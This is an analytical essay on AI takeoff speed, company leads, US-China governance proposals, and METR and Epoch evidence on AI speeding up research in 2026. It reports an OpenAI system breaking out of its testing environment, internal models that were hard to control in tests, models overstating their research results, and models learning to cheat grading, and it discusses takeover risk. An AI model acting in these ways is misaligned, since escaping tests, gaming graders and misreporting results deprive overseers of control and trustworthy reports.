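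Kokotajlo's group recommends Plan A, under which new research and training would take place only in special data centres. Inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Switzerland and Singapore would make sure that the operators recorded and published everything. Data centres that only answer customers' questions could stay private, but their chips would have slow connections to one another, which makes training very inefficient. The United States and China could then each check whether the other was cheating without needing better AI.

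The agreement might still collapse, for example in a conflict over Taiwan, and by then the world could have a hundred times as many chips as when the agreement began. If Kokotajlo's guess about how chips affect research speed is right, AI research would go about ten times as fast. If going from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year at the start of the agreement, it would then take about five weeks.

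To prevent such a race, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Both governments would have switches that could destroy the new data centres, so that if the agreement broke down, each would have roughly as many chips as before it. If they didn't trust the switches, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Each could then easily seize the other's in a crisis, and the owners would probably wreck the chips first.

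Under this plan, each government would have limited power to stop the other. Each would have to grant the other that power, since neither could take it by force, but it wouldn't depend on having a superior or even a well-aligned AI. They would have to agree before the new data centres were built, since a government is unlikely to give a rival the switch to machines it already relies on.

Under the plan, participants would publish every training method, which would also help anyone outside the agreement to catch up. Kokotajlo wants many companies and countries to catch up, because he fears that whoever controls the only advanced AI could take over. But a secret project could use the same methods, and would need fewer chips as those methods improved. Inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller hidden data centres, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about any pause.

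The plan may also fail for political reasons. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the plan's creators each gave it only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 15 to 18 per cent after an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment in July. The creators also estimated a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Even using Kokotajlo's higher figure, the chance that the agreement happens and survives ten years intact is only about 9 per cent. Friedman also objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

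Friedman's objection is fair on the politics, because the scenario is better evidence that inspection could work than that governments would agree to it. Kokotajlo himself regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks strict rules at home would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He also thinks Ngo may be right to criticise the plan for reinforcing the idea of a race with China, when a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything.

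### An order to withdraw two models

In June 2026, the American government showed that it could restrain a leading AI company without having comparable AI of its own. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an executive order that month which set up a voluntary system for giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice.

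The government needed only legal authority and a company that obeyed the law. This suggests that a government can stop an AI project in its own country without having a powerful AI. It also supports Christiano's expectation that governments would respond strongly to a company they considered dangerous.

Withholding two products for nineteen days is far less than Yudkowsky's argument requires. Taking a model away from customers doesn't by itself prevent its developer from training a stronger one. Washington also can't give orders to a laboratory in China, and the order could not have worked on a model that anyone can download, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

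Lawyers also disliked how the government used its power. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, wrote that the executive order relies on broad discretion and tries to avoid the usual process for making rules. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the beginnings of a workable system but should have made that system compulsory. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reported that by October the government still hadn't published the framework it was using to review models, and that the campaign group Protect Democracy had gone to court to obtain it. Secret rules are a poor basis for an agreement with China, because China would want to check that American companies were following them.

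The government stopped relying on compulsion. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves.

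### A hotline between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments took a small step towards cooperation on AI in September 2026, when the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents during a Chinese state visit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war. For example, if an American AI escaped and attacked Chinese computers, the American government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But a hotline doesn't limit what either country may build or let anybody inspect a data centre. It makes Plan A slightly easier to imagine, since the two governments at least accept AI as a subject for cooperation, but it has not restrained any project so far.

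### What one company can do alone

A company can also restrain itself and hope that others follow. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that this delay is very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

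But the delay is tiny when measured by how long it postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff and their AIs can spend the six weeks finding better methods to use when training begins. So Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales from a new model but very little time in the race to automate research.

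Waiting periods would have more effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Lifland estimated the effect of waiting throughout the takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate of the delay to superintelligence on a model from Lifland's group.

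| Wait before each new model helps with research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3½ to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The rule applies to each new model, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. It isn't much longer, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In calculating the figures for the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

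A four-month delay might be enough to finish a piece of safety research or repair some important software, but Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States can't make the risk very small without an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he considers a complete pause impossible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

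Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. This is Plan B. The more force it involved, the more it would depend on how China, which has nuclear weapons, responded.

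## What do the leads and the pace of AI show by late 2026?

Kokotajlo put American AI companies about six months ahead of Chinese ones in 2026, and Amodei thinks the American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Public test results are broadly consistent with both estimates, although they don't cover unreleased models. How much a lead of a few months matters depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and there is new evidence on that.

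### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because nearly every model fails it at first and the best models soon get almost everything right. It therefore can't show how far GPT-4 is behind the models of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index covers about 40 benchmarks from many fields, according to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026.

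The index gives each model an ability, *C*. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, which describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 0.2, a model five points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one 15 points above it should score 95 per cent. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models have taken both sets.

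Epoch AI's scores use arbitrary units, so GPT-5's 150 and the original GPT-4's roughly 126 don't mean that GPT-5 is a fifth more capable. Old scores can also change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but by November the model's score was 169.

### How long leads last

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

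These figures could exaggerate how close the companies are, because a company often replaces its own leading model. A better measure is how long a rival takes to match a particular model. The table shows this for four OpenAI models, using Epoch's scores from mid-2026.

| OpenAI model | Score | Rival model | Score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 150.5 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 6 weeks |
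| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 154.7 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 157.9 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.3 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 7 weeks |

In each case, a rival took three months or less to match the OpenAI model or come within a third of a point of it.

Anthropic then took what looked like a larger lead. On 9 November 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equals a little over four months of progress. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after Fable 5.2, and by 17 November Epoch had found that the two models roughly tied. OpenAI must have been developing Astra for some time,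 so Anthropic was never four months ahead.

The five-point gap was also within the margin of error. In the mid-2026 scores, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a range of 158 to 169 and GPT-5.5 Pro a range of 158 to 170. Researchers may know the difference between two models more precisely than either score, since some errors affect both equally, but a five-point gap is still weak evidence of a real lead.

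Which model is ahead also depends on the test. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind it in software engineering. Artificial Analysis used a separate index in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and put GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Fable 5.2 overall, but ahead of it in robotics and in a test of scientific research work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity, although they thought it was bad at software engineering.

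The two models were further apart on actual office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. None of the six met the standard on any task. Two models that tie on the index can therefore differ considerably in usefulness.

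Even so, none of these results suggests that one company has a decisive lead. They support the critics of *AGI Ruin* on this point, because a project trying to overpower its rivals in 2026 would have faced AI about as good as its own. They also support Yudkowsky's premise that others soon catch up, since most of these rivals took less than the six months he gave Facebook AI Research.

### Models that anyone can download

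Leads over open-weight models are especially important because anyone can download and use these models, including people with no interest in safety. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how long the best ones lagged behind the best closed models. At the start of December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

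The lag was longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Defenders with access to the closed models therefore have about half a year to fix the vulnerabilities they find before open-weight models catch up.

Over the first part of 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points on its general index. At 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months, so converting points to months gives only a rough estimate. The four months calculated for Fable 5.2's brief lead could easily be two or six.

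Abilities also become cheaper after their first release. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was about as capable as GPT-6 Astra but cost roughly 15 per cent as much per task. Critics expect this in a gradual takeoff, where recent frontier abilities soon become cheap enough for ordinary companies to use widely.

The companies disagree with governments, and governments with one another, about how followers stay so close. One method is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

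*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, they could pull away from followers that depend mainly on distillation, which would have no new answers to copy. Followers that rely mostly on their own research would keep improving at nearly the same rate. The three-month lag reflects a period when the leaders are still selling access, so it may not hold if they stop.

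### The models that companies don't release

A public index can compare only the models its testers can use. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day. One finished a much better model six months ago and has been using it for research since, while the other has only begun to train its next model. The index would show a tie, although the first company is at least six months ahead.

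In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Others thought the companies should stop training. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

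This press report is based on what employees believe, so it doesn't measure the gap. It describes both companies as having such models, which is some evidence against a single hidden leader. But it suggests that the two companies may be much further ahead of everyone else than the public scores show. That would fit Yudkowsky's premise that only a few actors have advanced AI for a while.

The report is also a problem for the critics' case, which depends on wide use of the slightly weaker systems. If companies withhold their best models, progress could be smooth inside two laboratories while everyone else sees either no progress or a sudden jump. Banks, hospitals and governments couldn't use the new models to strengthen their defences. The companies would have good reason to withhold them, since releasing a model they can't control could be worse, but doing so would still remove much of the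 benefit of a gradual takeoff.

### How fast was research at Anthropic?

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research inside a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear instructions.

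The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Either could be true without Anthropic having pulled away from its competitors, and OpenAI quickly tied with Fable 5.2, which suggests that Anthropic hadn't.

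METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), though other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica adds that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research speeding up further over the next year.

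Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is some evidence about leads, because it implies that Anthropic believes it has discoveries its rivals lack. Such a lead wouldn't show up on a public index until the company released models that used those discoveries.

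Anthropic's own warning system may also have been slow to respond. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In a fast-moving takeoff, a delay of several months in recognising such a change could use up most of a company's lead.

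### Can AI do the research by itself?

Faster research at Anthropic doesn't mean AI can replace its researchers. Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested this more directly by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the problem.

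Hong saw similar weaknesses in the November tests. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. But two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would.

Research can speed up a lot despite these failures. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with five weeks of programming and running experiments and five weeks of deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and doesn't help with the second, the project takes five and a half weeks. Research is then about 1.8 times as fast, even though the AI has no good ideas of its own. But AI can't make the project more than twice as fast until it also helps with the second part.

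Wiblin makes a related point about coding tests. By July 2026, the best models could often finish programming tasks that take a skilled person 12 to 24 hours. But when a model's average success rate on a set of tasks is 50%, METR's rule of thumb is that it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A company can let the model retry the tasks it sometimes completes, but still needs people for those it never completes.

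All of this favours Christiano's view that AI gets better at research gradually. By the end of 2026, AI was clearly speeding up research while still failing at important parts of it.

But the evidence on how much time remains is weaker. Epoch tested models from the middle of the year, and the companies' internal models were reportedly much stronger by November. A gain of 15 per cent is also a poor guide to how soon a model will achieve the rest. If each new generation of models doubled the share, reaching 100 per cent would take three generations, or nine to eighteen months at three to six months per generation. Nobody knows whether progress will be that steady, or whether inventing better methods will be much harder to learn.

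### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

The METR report persuaded one group of forecasters that very little time remains. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down a great deal. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

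The forecasters calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier pace. This follows roughly from METR's figures. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7. The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, limited to cases where AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
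| Extending the recent rise in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The five dates are close together, but they aren't independent evidence, because several depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. The true speed-up could also be much smaller. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's progress were as little as 1.3 times or as much as three times as fast as before. If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the change, it makes progress about 1.24 times as fast in the first case and 2.6 times as fast in the second.

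Before the METR report, the group's own models had made such a large speed-up seem very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's version, which predicted the fastest progress, gave a less than 4 per cent chance that by November AI would speed up progress by a factor of at least 1.7. The forecasters decided that their model had been wrong. They could have given more weight to the possibility that METR's estimate was too high, especially since most of the best evidence for it is secret.

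In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared real progress with *AI 2027*, their group's earlier scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's estimate for automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. Coding counts as automated when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said their forecasts had shortened only slightly. Three months later, they estimated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

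Every forecast update in 2026 moved in the same direction, which makes a long takeoff less likely. But the forecasts changed too much within a few months to be good evidence that superhuman AI will arrive in a particular year.

A takeoff that began in 2027 would support Yudkowsky's side on how much time there is, but it wouldn't show that one company would win. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the weights.

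### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Christiano also appears to expect a faster takeoff than he once did. According to Kokotajlo's report of a conversation in the spring of 2026, Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff, as defined by his own test, at 40 per cent. The report gives no reasons for the estimate and may leave out qualifications.

By 2026 there was no sign of the four-year doubling of world output that the test requires. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. That would be extraordinary growth for an industry, but the revenue would be less than 0.2 per cent of world output. Revenue understates how much customers gain from AI, but not by nearly enough to close the gap. If AI could do almost all intellectual work by 2028, there might not be time for four years of rapid growth before the economy started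 to double every year. Factories, robots and regulation could still delay yearly doubling and make the takeoff slow by this test.

Perfectly smooth growth can fail the test if it is fast enough, as in the earlier example of quadrupling AI output, so a 60 per cent chance of failing the test isn't a 60 per cent chance of a sudden jump. Kokotajlo's account suggests that Christiano has moved towards Yudkowsky on speed, but it doesn't show that Christiano has changed his mind about jumps or the need for a pivotal act.

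One of their few direct bets also favoured Yudkowsky. In 2021, Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view of the pace of AI, though both men had thought it unlikely.

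In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat the grading. His example of the employee who cares only about a good performance review illustrates the same problem. The danger he described comes from the most advanced companies' ordinary training methods, so stopping rivals would not remove it.

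Christiano's warning therefore does little to support the view that a gradual takeoff is safe. It supports Yudkowsky's judgement that people may have very little time, but it is also a reason not to trust the leading company's AI with a pivotal act.

### Short leads and fast research

A lead of a few months can coexist with very fast progress, because a lead is measured in time, not in the amount of progress made. The table's first column gives gaps measured or estimated in late 2026. The other columns show how long the progress within each gap would take at the old pace if the leader's research sped up and the follower stayed the same number of days or months behind.

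| Gap | Progress at 1.9 times the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra: about 8 days | 15 days | 80 days |
| Best closed model ahead of best open-weight model: 3 months | 6 months | 2½ years |
| The same in cybersecurity: 6 to 7 months | About 1 year | 5 to 6 years |

Kokotajlo thought a lead worth 30 years of ordinary progress would be decisive. For a three-month lead to be worth that much, research would have to be 120 times as fast as before, and for a lead of six and a half months, about 55 times as fast. METR estimated that research at Anthropic was about twice as fast, so the leads that people could measure in 2026 were far from decisive.

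The leads could still become more important within a year or two. If AI took over the remaining parts of research, the leading company's progress might speed up long before its followers' did, particularly if it kept its best model to itself. Whether that produced a decisive lead would depend on how large the hidden gap already was, how long the acceleration lasted and how soon others copied or stole the results. Public scores are little help in estimating any of these.

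Fast progress also limits what defenders can do with a short gap. If the best open-weight models remain about six months behind closed models in cybersecurity, defenders have about six months to prepare for whatever the closed models can do, however quickly AI improves. At today's pace, they have to deal with six months of new attack methods. If AI research becomes ten times as fast, they may have to deal with five years' worth in the same six months, and they would need AI to speed up checking and repairs by nearly as much.
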